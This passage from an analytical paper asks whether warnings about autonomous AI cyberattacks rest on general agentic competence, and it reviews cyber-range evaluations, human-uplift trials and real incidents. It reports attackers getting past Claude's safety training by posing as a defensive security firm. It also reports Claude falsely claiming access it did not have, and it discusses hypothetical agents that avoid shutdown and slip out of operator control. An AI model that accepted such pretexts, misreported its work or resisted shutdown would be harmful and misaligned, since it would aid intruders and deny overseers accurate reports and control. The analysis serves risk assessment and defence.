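These ratings are judgements about old systems, not measurements, but they suggest that autonomy is a poor guide to breadth. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, although AlphaGo only plays Go and Claude can work in several domains. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four but less general than either language model. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts fixed automation at the lowest level of its scale, although it scores at least 0.95 out of 1 for autonomy on scripted workflows. Fixed automation fails when conditions change slightly.

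The agent that Kott and colleagues describe would act alone when the enemy was jamming communications and take orders when a human controller could reach it. Its skills would be the same in both situations.

Goal complexity is the dimension closest to planning, but its highest level also includes generating new goals without limit, which general agentic competence doesn't require. A system can plan, recover and adapt to achieve a goal that a person gave it, so the definition doesn't assume G3, the premise that AI systems will pursue goals themselves. The definition also leaves out Carlsmith's strategic awareness.

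A computer network fits awkwardly into the efficacy scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated ones, "mediated" ones in which the system affects the world only through people, and physical ones. An agent that deletes a company's files hasn't acted in a simulation or through a person, but it hasn't moved a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude as acting mainly through people, with some capacity to affect the world more directly by operating a computer. That direct route matters most for an agent that works entirely on live networks, and it would be misleading to describe such an agent as having low efficacy.

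### Four hard cases

A worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another without help, typically by exploiting a vulnerability. It can infect thousands of computers without any further action by its author, so it is highly autonomous, but it only follows instructions the author wrote in advance. Some worms carry several exploits and try another when one fails. This looks like recovery, but the author anticipated the failure and supplied the alternative. Chollet would ask whether the program can handle a situation that neither it nor its developer has encountered. An ordinary worm cannot, and it stops spreading when none of its exploits work on the machines it reaches.

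*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how brittle scripted attacks are. The experiment ran scripted attacks on an emulated company network, had AI agents change the network's defences, and then ran the same attacks again. The scripted attacker began with a foothold on one machine, valid credentials for another, and a list of sensitive files to look for. Of the 1,782 attempted changes, 46.7% reduced the attack's progress without breaking ordinary connections. Combining several successful changes cut the number of completed attack steps by 52%, and the benefit levelled off by the fourth change. The experiment deliberately excluded attackers that could change their plans, as a human would to get around a new firewall rule, so that any difference between runs would come from the defence.

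Unlike a worm, a classical attack planner can plan. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting point to the target, and it may find a route that no human noticed. But in the purest version, a person gives the planner a complete model of the network, including every machine, connection and vulnerability and what each exploit achieves. The planner therefore faces no uncertainty, and Legg and Hutter explicitly say that intelligence is not the ability to deal with a fully known environment. If an administrator has patched one server since the person built the model, the plan may fail at that server, and the planner will have no way to determine why.

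Better planners can recover from some failures. Frydman and colleagues describe planning-based agents that maintain a model of the network's current state and build their plans from it, so they can replan after a failure. But these agents can handle only the kinds of machine and action that their designers described. If a problem involves anything else, they can't represent it and so can't solve it.

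An expert chatbot without tools fails for a different reason. It may know far more about hacking than most professionals, but it can't send a packet to a network. Legg and Hutter argue that containing a lot of knowledge doesn't make a library intelligent, because something must be able to use that knowledge effectively for a purpose. A chatbot can do more than a library, though. If a user reports that a command has failed, a good chatbot can suggest a cause and revise the plan. The model and the user then share the work of planning and recovery.

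The chatbot may therefore already have the competence and lack only a way to act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that adding tools or memory can change an agent's profile considerably even when the underlying model stays the same. Their ratings of ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't isolate this effect, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also better at reasoning. Still, it makes sense to assess the whole system, meaning the model together with its scaffold. A model that only supplies knowledge as a chatbot may be a competent agent in another system, so assessing only the chatbot could easily underestimate what someone might build with the same model.

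Of the four, only a language-model agent on a network it has never seen might have all three parts. Frydman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rigaki and colleagues in which pre-trained language models played the attacker in NetSecGame, a simulated network. Without any training on that environment, the models matched or outperformed agents that researchers had trained for the task by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). This is evidence that the models can adapt to a new environment, though only in a simulation.

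The strength of such evidence depends on what "never seen" means. A network may be new to the agent even if the agent's training data contains many examples of the software on it, the usual misconfigurations and the standard ways to exploit them. The test is more demanding the more the network differs from anything in the training data, but outsiders often can't check what a developer trained a model on.

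Even a convincing success would show only that the agent's competence transfers from one network to another. To test whether it is general, one would have to give the same system different work, such as repairing a database or preparing accounts, without retraining it. An agent built on a general-purpose language model may well manage this, but one trained only on intrusions might not, even if the two were equally dangerous to a network.

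### A four-step scale

The cases suggest a scale with four steps:

| Step | What the system can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scripted automation | Follows steps and branches that a person wrote in advance | Situations the author did not foresee |
| 2. Competence bound to one domain | Plans, recovers and adapts within one field, such as driving or network intrusion | Work outside that field, unless developers retrain or rebuild it |
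| 3. Competence that transfers across digital tasks | Plans, recovers and adapts in many kinds of computer work, including kinds nobody specifically prepared it for | Many cognitive tasks unlike computer work |
| 4. General intelligence at the human level | Matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones | Some tasks at which people remain better |

General agentic competence begins at step 3. The worm is at step 1, and the self-driving car is a fair example of step 2. The pure planner falls between steps 1 and 2, because it makes plans that nobody wrote for it but cannot recover or adapt. The chatbot is not on the scale until someone connects it to tools. The language-model agent is at step 2 or step 3, depending on what else it can do.

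The scale doesn't measure autonomy or knowledge of a particular field. A company could require a person to approve every command from a step 3 system, and someone could release a worm with no supervision. A step 2 system that specialises in intrusions might know more about them than a step 3 system that is only adequate at a hundred office jobs.

The scale also doesn't specify how often a system must succeed before an ability counts. Morris and colleagues rightly insist that breadth means little without performance, since a program that attempts everything and usually fails isn't useful. A success rate of one in ten would be too low for most work, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand companies with few resources, provided that the failures don't expose the attack. The threshold should therefore depend on the task.

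The higher steps are harder to test. An evaluator can distinguish step 1 from step 2 by changing the environment in ways the developers did not anticipate, and step 2 from step 3 by giving the system unfamiliar work in another digital field. Testing for step 4 requires comparing the system with skilled people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing efforts neither cover that range nor compare machines with people robustly enough.

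A system's place on the scale doesn't show how much of its ability an attack requires. If a step 3 agent carries out an intrusion, a step 2 system might also have been able to do it. The arguments about autonomous attacks therefore depend on the lowest step at which a system can carry one out. If scripts or a specialised hacking system are enough, the arguments need no premise about general ability. If an attack requires competence that transfers across digital tasks, they need a limited version of G1, the premise that AI will have broad ability. They would need to assume human-level ability as well only if an attack required step 4.

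## What carrying out an intrusion demands

An intrusion has roughly five stages. The attacker surveys the target, gets in somewhere, gains higher privileges there, moves to other machines, and finally does what they came to do, such as copying a database. This division is a simplification, since real attacks go back and forth between stages, but it is useful because the stages differ a lot in how much they depend on specialised knowledge and how much on planning, recovery and adaptation.

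### Knowledge and competence at each stage

Scanning tools already do much of the surveying. They list the machines on a network and the software each one runs, and someone with training knows which entries to examine further. Working out what the list omits is harder. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on several simulated networks and found that the systems missed hidden parts of the target that an attacker could have used. Knowing more about hacking doesn't help much in finding these parts if the attacker never looks beyond the list.

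The domain-uplift argument fits getting in better than any other stage of an intrusion, because finding a new vulnerability and writing an exploit for it can take the deepest specialised knowledge of the whole operation. Exploit benchmarks test that skill by itself. But many attackers get in without it. TechInformed cites figures from the security company Mandiant, whose investigations in 2024 traced 33% of intrusions to exploits, 16% to stolen credentials and 14% to phishing. Attackers can also buy a stolen password or a working exploit, relying on somebody else's knowledge.

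An attacker who has just got in usually has an ordinary user's rights and wants an administrator's. Getting them takes detailed knowledge of operating systems and of the mistakes people make when setting them up. There are many known methods, and most fail on any given machine, so a lot of the work is trying them and reading the results. A script can try the methods, but it handles results its author didn't expect badly, such as a method that partly works or a tool that crashes.

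Moving between machines needs the most planning. The attacker starts without knowing the network's layout. Each new machine reveals a few more connections and may reveal a password that works elsewhere, so the plan has to keep changing. The attacker also has to remember which accounts work where and which routes led nowhere. Little of this is specific to hacking, and a plumber tracing a leak through an old building does something similar. *AgentCyberRange* found that AI systems struggled with the long chains of steps that follow entry.

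The last stage may need hardly any knowledge of hacking. Someone stealing research has to tell the current design from an abandoned draft among forty thousand files, which depends on understanding the company's business. Someone sabotaging a factory has to understand the machinery. Test instructions usually remove this difficulty by specifying exactly what to get.

Scripts can carry out some intrusions from start to finish. A worm can skip any machine that doesn't respond as expected, because its author doesn't mind which machines it reaches. An attacker who wants something from one particular organisation can't skip machines so freely. A targeted intrusion into an unfamiliar network therefore seems to need at least step 2 on the scale, the ability to plan, recover and adapt within one field.

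### Why recovery matters

Small failure rates add up over a long attack, as in the earlier example of a 30-step task. If all n steps of an attack must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. The best-known test of AI attackers has 32 steps. At that length, the chance of finishing is about 19% if p = 0.95 and about 72% if p = 0.99.

If the attacker can repair a share r of the failures, the chance of getting through a step becomes:

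p′ = p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, p′ is 0.99, so this attacker is as likely to finish the chain as one who fails at one step in a hundred and can't repair any failures. Either attacker would have to roughly halve the share of steps that end in unrepaired failure to have the same chance of finishing a chain twice as long.

The attacker also has to notice a failure before repairing it. If they notice only half of their failures and can fix 80% of those, r falls to 0.4, p′ to 0.97, and the chance of finishing 32 steps to about 38%.

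The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that failure at one doesn't affect the others, and neither is true of a real network. An attacker who wrongly believes that a password works may base the next several steps on it, so one error causes more. Someone who doesn't understand a piece of software may fail at it every time, however often they retry. Dependence can also help the attacker, since lessons from one machine often apply to the next. Many networks also offer several routes to the target, so one failed step need not end the attack. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the basic point about recovery still holds.

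### What went wrong in 2025

Early in 2026, published evidence suggested that AI systems were bad at recovering from errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, attributed the limits of autonomous attacks to systems' inability to carry out long sequences of actions reliably. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person intervened. Losing track of state is probably the most damaging of these failures, because an agent that is wrong about the current state cannot plan the next step or tell that the last one failed.

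Other tests had similar results. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents working on capture-the-flag challenges often succeeded at the first try but failed to debug their work or change strategy after an error. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, describes models that did well at individual tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or deal with errors they had caused. In the formula's terms, p was often fairly high but r was low.

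The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published in February, and the latest dated event in its discussion of automated attacks is from November 2025. Its list of failures therefore describes models that developers have since replaced. The report also stated that no one had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world, but the Hugging Face intrusion in July made that statement out of date.

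### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected the activity in mid-September. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to infiltrate about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past Claude's safety training by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests.

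Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only at critical decision points. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the attackers set the objectives and rough constraints, while Claude handled the surveying, exploitation, movement between machines and data collection. The attackers used familiar open-source tools and put most of their effort into the software that connected those tools to Claude. That software also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked like routine security work. So some of the planning was probably built into the software, which people had designed, even though Claude made many of the decisions.

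Claude also regularly overstated its success. It reported access it didn't have and presented publicly available information as a significant discovery. People had to check whether credentials worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign.

This makes the 80 to 90% figure easy to misread. It measures Claude's share of the work, and the people's smaller share included the checking that made the rest usable. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success won't try to fix it. If Claude had worked alone, it could have based its next step on any of its false claims. GTG-1002 is good evidence that a model could do most of the labour of an intrusion in 2025, but much weaker evidence that a model could have run one alone.

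Outsiders can't easily check the figure either. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story* complains that Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as file hashes, internet addresses and logs, that security companies usually release to help defenders search for the same attacker. The source isn't authoritative, but the complaint is reasonable. The Paul, Weiss memo doesn't confirm the figure, because it takes the number from Anthropic. The missing traces don't show that the campaign was invented or exaggerated, and Anthropic's admission that Claude made false claims makes its account slightly more credible. Still, the percentage is best treated as one company's estimate.

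### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses cyber ranges to measure how well models can carry out a whole attack. The best known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

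*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent with a simple scaffold and a standard collection of security tools. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). No model can process that much text at once, so the scaffold condenses earlier parts of the record as the run goes on. Keeping track of the operation therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

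A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newest range, "Zero Energy", represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI gave it stronger security and did not plant a route to the target, as it had in The Last Ones.

These are the main results that AISI has published, including one from a joint assessment with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI):

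| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Best model by August 2026 | 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
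| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model completed both ranges. The later version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. Luck could account for that increase with so few attempts, but the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest a real improvement.

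By August 2026, CAISI (2026) had reported that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, averaged 17 and completed the range once in ten attempts.

The compounding formula also fits these results poorly. A system that had a 0.953 chance of getting past each step, and stopped at its first unrepaired failure, would average 16 steps and finish all 32 in about a fifth of its attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished in ten attempts. That could be bad luck, since such a system would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. The later version of Mythos Preview is a clearer case. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, which implies a success rate of about 0.984 per step. At that rate it should have completed the seven steps of Cooling Tower about 89% of the time, but it did so in only three of ten runs.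 Designers decide what counts as a step, and some steps are evidently much harder than others.

Comparing two models gives more direct evidence on whether planning or knowledge is the obstacle. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, which test specific skills in isolation. On The Last Ones it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This hints that completing a chain takes something the narrow tasks don't measure. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that a stall could mean either that the model lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Knowing how far each model got isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

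Models completed more steps as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. This also suggests that an intrusion depends partly on recovering from failure, because extra tokens don't add to what a model learned in training but do let it interpret a failure, leave a dead end and try something else. A full run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, much less than 20 hours of an expert's time.

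### An attack path that nobody planted

On a range with a planted route, the agent has to find and follow a path that the designer made sure exists. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that nearly complete The Last Ones. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time. A model that can follow a long route through a weak network evidently can't always find one through a hardened network. The two tests differ in both route and defences, so the results can't show which mattered more.

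According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the first attempt. Its typical run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

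AISI's description of how the models worked is more informative than their scores. The models came up with ideas for attacking the protected services and tested them by experiment, combined findings from different systems, and wrote their own tools or fixed broken ones. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is close to adaptation and recovery, and hard to reconcile with agents that can't get past a simple error. On a network without active defenders, the failures of 2025 no longer seem to decide the outcome for the best models.

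They haven't disappeared, however. Irregular's scenario tests require planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives that model an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about two attempts in five still failed. A model can get a perfect score on one range and a much lower score on a different set of attacks.

### What changes when someone is watching

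None of these ranges has active defenders. The Last Ones has no defensive tools either, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alert there. Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was monitoring the network and responding to the attack.

Monitoring makes it much harder to recover from failures. On an undefended range, a failed attempt costs only time and tokens, so the agent can keep trying. On a monitored network, it may also reveal the attacker. In the earlier example, the attacker failed at 5% of steps and could repair 80% of those failures. If defenders shut the attacker out after half of those repairable failures, the chance of finishing 32 steps falls from about 72% to 38%, the same as if the attacker had overlooked half of the failures. Defenders can also change the network during the attack, so the attacker has to adapt to people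 as well as machines. *AgentCyberRange* found that AI systems could alter their malicious code to get around defences on a machine but still left warning signs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

The ranges leave out most of the second stage too. The Last Ones begins when the attacker is already inside the network. AISI intended Zero Energy to be harder, but a configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The simulated company was small, had no real users, and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. It told the models exactly what to obtain, so the runs don't test whether a model can decide what is worth stealing.

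Other features of the tests make the results understate what the agents can do. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve performance. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI describing its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But many organisations have no such team. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Given the security practices his agency commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely",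 that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

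## The argument that general competence returns

If Haigh is right about the newest models, a warning about autonomous attacks doesn't have to assume a human attacker who can plan and recover from failures, as the domain-uplift argument did. It has to assume a machine that can. The argument that general competence returns builds on this difference in six steps:

- R1: In uplift arguments, a person carries out the attack with a model's help.
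- R2: In autonomous attacks, the AI system carries it out.
- R3: Carrying out an attack on unfamiliar systems takes planning, recovery and adaptation.
- R4: These abilities are general, not specific to hacking.
- R5: So the misuse argument now rests on a claim about general agentic competence.
- R6: That claim is close enough to the one that the uplift framing avoided.

If all six hold, people who class autonomous attacks as misuse are relying on something like the general-intelligence argument after all.

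The list is a reconstruction, but similar claims appear in writing on AI and hacking. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) illustrates R1. It mostly treats AI as a tool for human hackers and considers autonomy separately, because there was no evidence yet that language models could complete several phases of an attack unaided. For R2, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) contrasts older hacking tools, which passively carry out an operator's intent, with agents that adapt their own tactics and can leave the operator with little part in the attack. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) comes close to R3. In its account, older automation follows a fixed workflow until a person updates its rules, whereas an agent revises its actions as results come in.

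R3 covers only unfamiliar systems, so the argument doesn't apply to an ordinary worm. R4 could mean only that words like "planning" describe many activities, which is true but doesn't help, since a chess program plans too. Or it could mean that a system able to plan and recover inside a network can also do so in other digital work. R5 depends on this second, stronger meaning. Without it, R1 to R3 lead only to step 2 on the scale, competence bound to one domain, and an argument about autonomous attacks could rely on competence in one domain instead.

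The next two sections test R4 and R6, the most disputable premises. R1 and R2 are easier to test because the research organisation RAND has given the same hacking challenges to people with chatbots and to AI agents.

### The same challenges, with and without people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports an AISI-commissioned randomised trial with 157 people, ranging from novices to those with technical backgrounds. Half had leading chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. All of them had eight hours to work through challenges that included three complete attack chains.

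The estimated uplift in finishing a chain was generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. A trial of this size could miss a moderate effect, especially within each skill group, so the result doesn't prove that the chatbots were useless.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue, as opposed to an "execution" boost across all the tasks. This is roughly what we would expect if R1 is right, because a chatbot can get a novice started but the novice still has to get through the rest of the chain.

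*Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after the slang term for attackers who depend on other people's programs, found a similarly modest benefit. The 38 novices in the study got nearly one step further on average when they had AI-written code.

RAND then gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, and the model fees totaled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking.

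The formula for uplift still works when an agent does everything, but it gives different results. In the earlier invented example, a model that supplied only knowledge added three percentage points to the amateurs' 1% chance of success and thirty to the trained staff's 10%. Suppose instead that an agent can do the whole job 60% of the time, whoever starts it. The amateurs now gain 59 points and the trained staff 50. The person's skill affects only the baseline, because P(success with AI) is the agent's success rate.

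This suggests a way to check R2. The more completely the system carries out an attack, the less its success should depend on who is using it.

### What else differed between RAND's tests

RAND compared old models used as chatbots with new models used as agents, so it can't determine how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the way they were used. Separating the two would require testing both old and new models as chatbots and as agents.

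*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the same three Claude models as assistants to people and as agents. The researchers ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and had access to a chat assistant that could run the three models. The researchers also tested agents using these models on the same challenges. The best agent, using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

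The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could make up to three attempts at each challenge and the result is from the best of twelve combinations of agent and model. Even so, it suggests that letting a model direct itself can improve its results a lot. The model matters too, since the same agent scored only 1,100 points with the weaker Haiku 3.5.

In the chat sessions, by contrast, success depended heavily on the user. Players with more experience using AI for security work succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little or none. Less expert players often gave the assistant too little context and then kept pursuing a wrong approach. The agents sometimes got stuck in the same way.

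The chat logs also complicate R1. Contestants typically ran whatever command the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The person who wrote the challenges thought these users had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. They ran the commands but did little of the planning or checking. R1 is more plausible as a claim about who has to supply judgement than about who runs the commands, and many of these users supplied very little judgement.

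Refusals are another difference. Half of the people with AI in RAND's human trial had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. Some of the chatbots' poor results may therefore be due to safeguards, which don't bear on R1.

RAND's agents also had some help. People stepped in when a process stopped responding, a small act of recovery that the agents didn't perform themselves. But noticing a stalled process takes no knowledge of hacking, and a timer in the scaffold could probably do it. In another case, one model built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. The figures of an hour and $20 may therefore be slightly low for an agent starting from nothing.

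A more serious limitation is that nobody was trying to detect the agents or shut them out. The challenges also did not measure how much AI might help defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a more demanding kind of contest, in which teams attack one another while defending identical systems. RAND's agent test supports R2 for exposed, poorly defended systems but does not settle whether it holds for well-defended ones.

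RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, so the test doesn't show directly what a novice would do. A criminal case gives better evidence. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server, where an attacker had been running Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In many sessions he gave only vague, unskilled instructions, and Claude researched the exposed services, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote the exploit code and checked that the access worked.

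The fourteen companies he breached were real, so the case is hard to dismiss as a laboratory result. But it involves only one attacker, and little can be concluded about how reliably his attacks worked without knowing how many companies he failed to breach.

R2 is also a matter of degree. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the agents in the GTG-1002 campaign only semi-autonomous. That seems right, given how much of Claude's work people had to check. By mid-2026, though, agents could do most or all of the work on easy targets for someone who knew very little.

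### Has the competence only moved?

One objection to the whole argument is that misuse arguments never stopped relying on general competence. U4 already assumed an attacker who could plan and deal with failures, and in an autonomous attack the same competence merely comes from a machine.

This is correct about what an attack requires, but it does not address what the argument has to prove. Nobody seriously doubts that some malicious people can plan, so U4 needed little evidence for that. It is much more disputable that a machine can plan its way through an unfamiliar network, and the tests of 2025 gave good reasons to doubt it. Moving the competence to the machine therefore replaces an assumption almost everyone accepts with one that needs evidence.

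The move also affects how many attacks are possible, because people with the necessary skill are scarce. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* gives the example of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, which Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment has studied. Within weeks of the invasion, Russia had used up its initial technical resources and its operators turned to much cruder methods. Training another skilled operator takes years, but anyone with access to a capable agent can start another copy by paying for the computing.

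*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) makes the related argument that contests between agents and human experts miss the most important extra risk, which comes from the speed of agents and the ability to run many at once. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares $109 in model fees for one agent framework with $17,218 for equivalent human labour. The paper promotes that framework, so the comparison probably favours it, but even a tenth of the saving would matter to a criminal.

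Some evidence suggests that agents substitute for human skill instead of multiplying it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. Agents seemed to help less capable teams more, although teams that choose to use agents may also differ in other ways.

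A more careful version of the objection is that attackers still need some of the competence themselves. Anthropic has found that the scaffolding attackers build around a model is a more lasting sign of a high-risk attacker than the techniques they ask it for. Good scaffolding lets the model link the stages of an attack with little human input, and building it takes skill.

But thousands of people can use a scaffold that one person built. RAND's agents ran on Claude Code, which is available to the public, and Anthropic reports that the most technically sophisticated attackers are no longer the only ones who work across the whole sequence of attack stages. The builder also cannot foresee what an agent will find in a particular network, so the model has to decide how to respond during the attack, and R3 is about these decisions.

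### Arguing from results alone

Another objection is that a claim about risk doesn't need a theory of why a system succeeds. An insurer can set premiums for house fires without understanding combustion if it has good records of past fires. Likewise, someone could cite the fourteen breached companies and conclude that AI attacks are dangerous without any premise about general competence. If so, R5 is false, because the misuse argument can rest on results.

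That is right for some purposes. If agents have broken into companies with exposed, unpatched services, they can probably break into similar companies, and that is enough reason to patch the services, whatever one thinks about machine intelligence.

However, most warnings about autonomous attacks also cover networks that nobody has tested and models that don't exist yet. A record of results supports conclusions about similar cases, and someone has to decide which cases are similar.

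GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on AISI's hardened range. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of doing this well, so GPT-6.2 Astra can almost certainly beat that range most of the time. But all twelve runs were on one network, and another twelve there would add almost nothing to what we know about how the model would perform on a different one.

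An agent that has successfully attacked many ordinary company networks may have learned a large catalogue of common mistakes and how to exploit them, or it may be able to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves. These explanations predict similar results on another ordinary network, but quite different results at a company that runs unusual software. Any judgment about whether that company should worry therefore assumes one of the two explanations.

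UK AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview later succeeded at 73% of them. Extending that trend to harder targets assumes that whatever produced the improvement will help with those too.

So the objection fails for the broader warnings, but the theory they need can be fairly modest. If investigators could test agents on a random sample of real company networks, ordinary statistics would justify conclusions about the other networks, even without an explanation of why the agents succeeded. Without such a sample, the argument must assume that an agent's skill transfers from one network to another. That assumption takes the argument as far as step 2, but it reaches general agentic competence only if R4 is true.

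### How quietly the premise returns

Some writers on autonomous attacks openly state their premise about general ability, including Ee, Rosen and colleagues in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report for IAPS. They define these agents, or HACCAs, as AI systems that can run a cyber campaign through its many stages by themselves, about as well as the best criminal gangs or state-backed hackers do now. At a minimum, a HACCA would match an operation by ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. This minimum is the middle level of RAND's five-level scale, which runs from one amateur spending up to $1,000 to states that can devote 1,000 people and $1 billion to a single operation.

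Ee and colleagues say that AI systems would have to improve in two separate areas to reach this level: what they call "general" agentic capabilities, and offensive cyber capabilities. They say the systems of early 2026 are weak at long-horizon planning, keeping track of the state of an operation, and recovering from errors. This is very nearly R3.

Their definition also requires more than hacking. A HACCA operating without support would need to run its own servers, coordinate many copies of itself, obtain money and computing power, avoid shutdown and adapt to new defences. Some of this work, such as renting computers or managing funds, has little to do with breaking into networks. A system that could do all of it would have some breadth by definition, whatever the evidence on R4. Human operators could take over parts of the work, but Ee and colleagues point out that this would help investigators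 trace the attack to those operators.

Their forecast relies on general ability too. They extrapolate the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete half of the time. They use AISI's figures for hacking and, for the operational work, software engineering results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. If these trends continue, AI systems would reach tasks that take a person a month in late 2028 for software engineering and in the second quarter of 2030 for hacking. Ee and colleagues call the method naive and warn that progress differs between fields. Still, using software engineering as a proxy for running a criminal operation makes sense only if some of the ability transfers.

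They also consider what would happen if operators lost control of a HACCA. That raises questions about a system's goals, which R1 to R6 do not cover.

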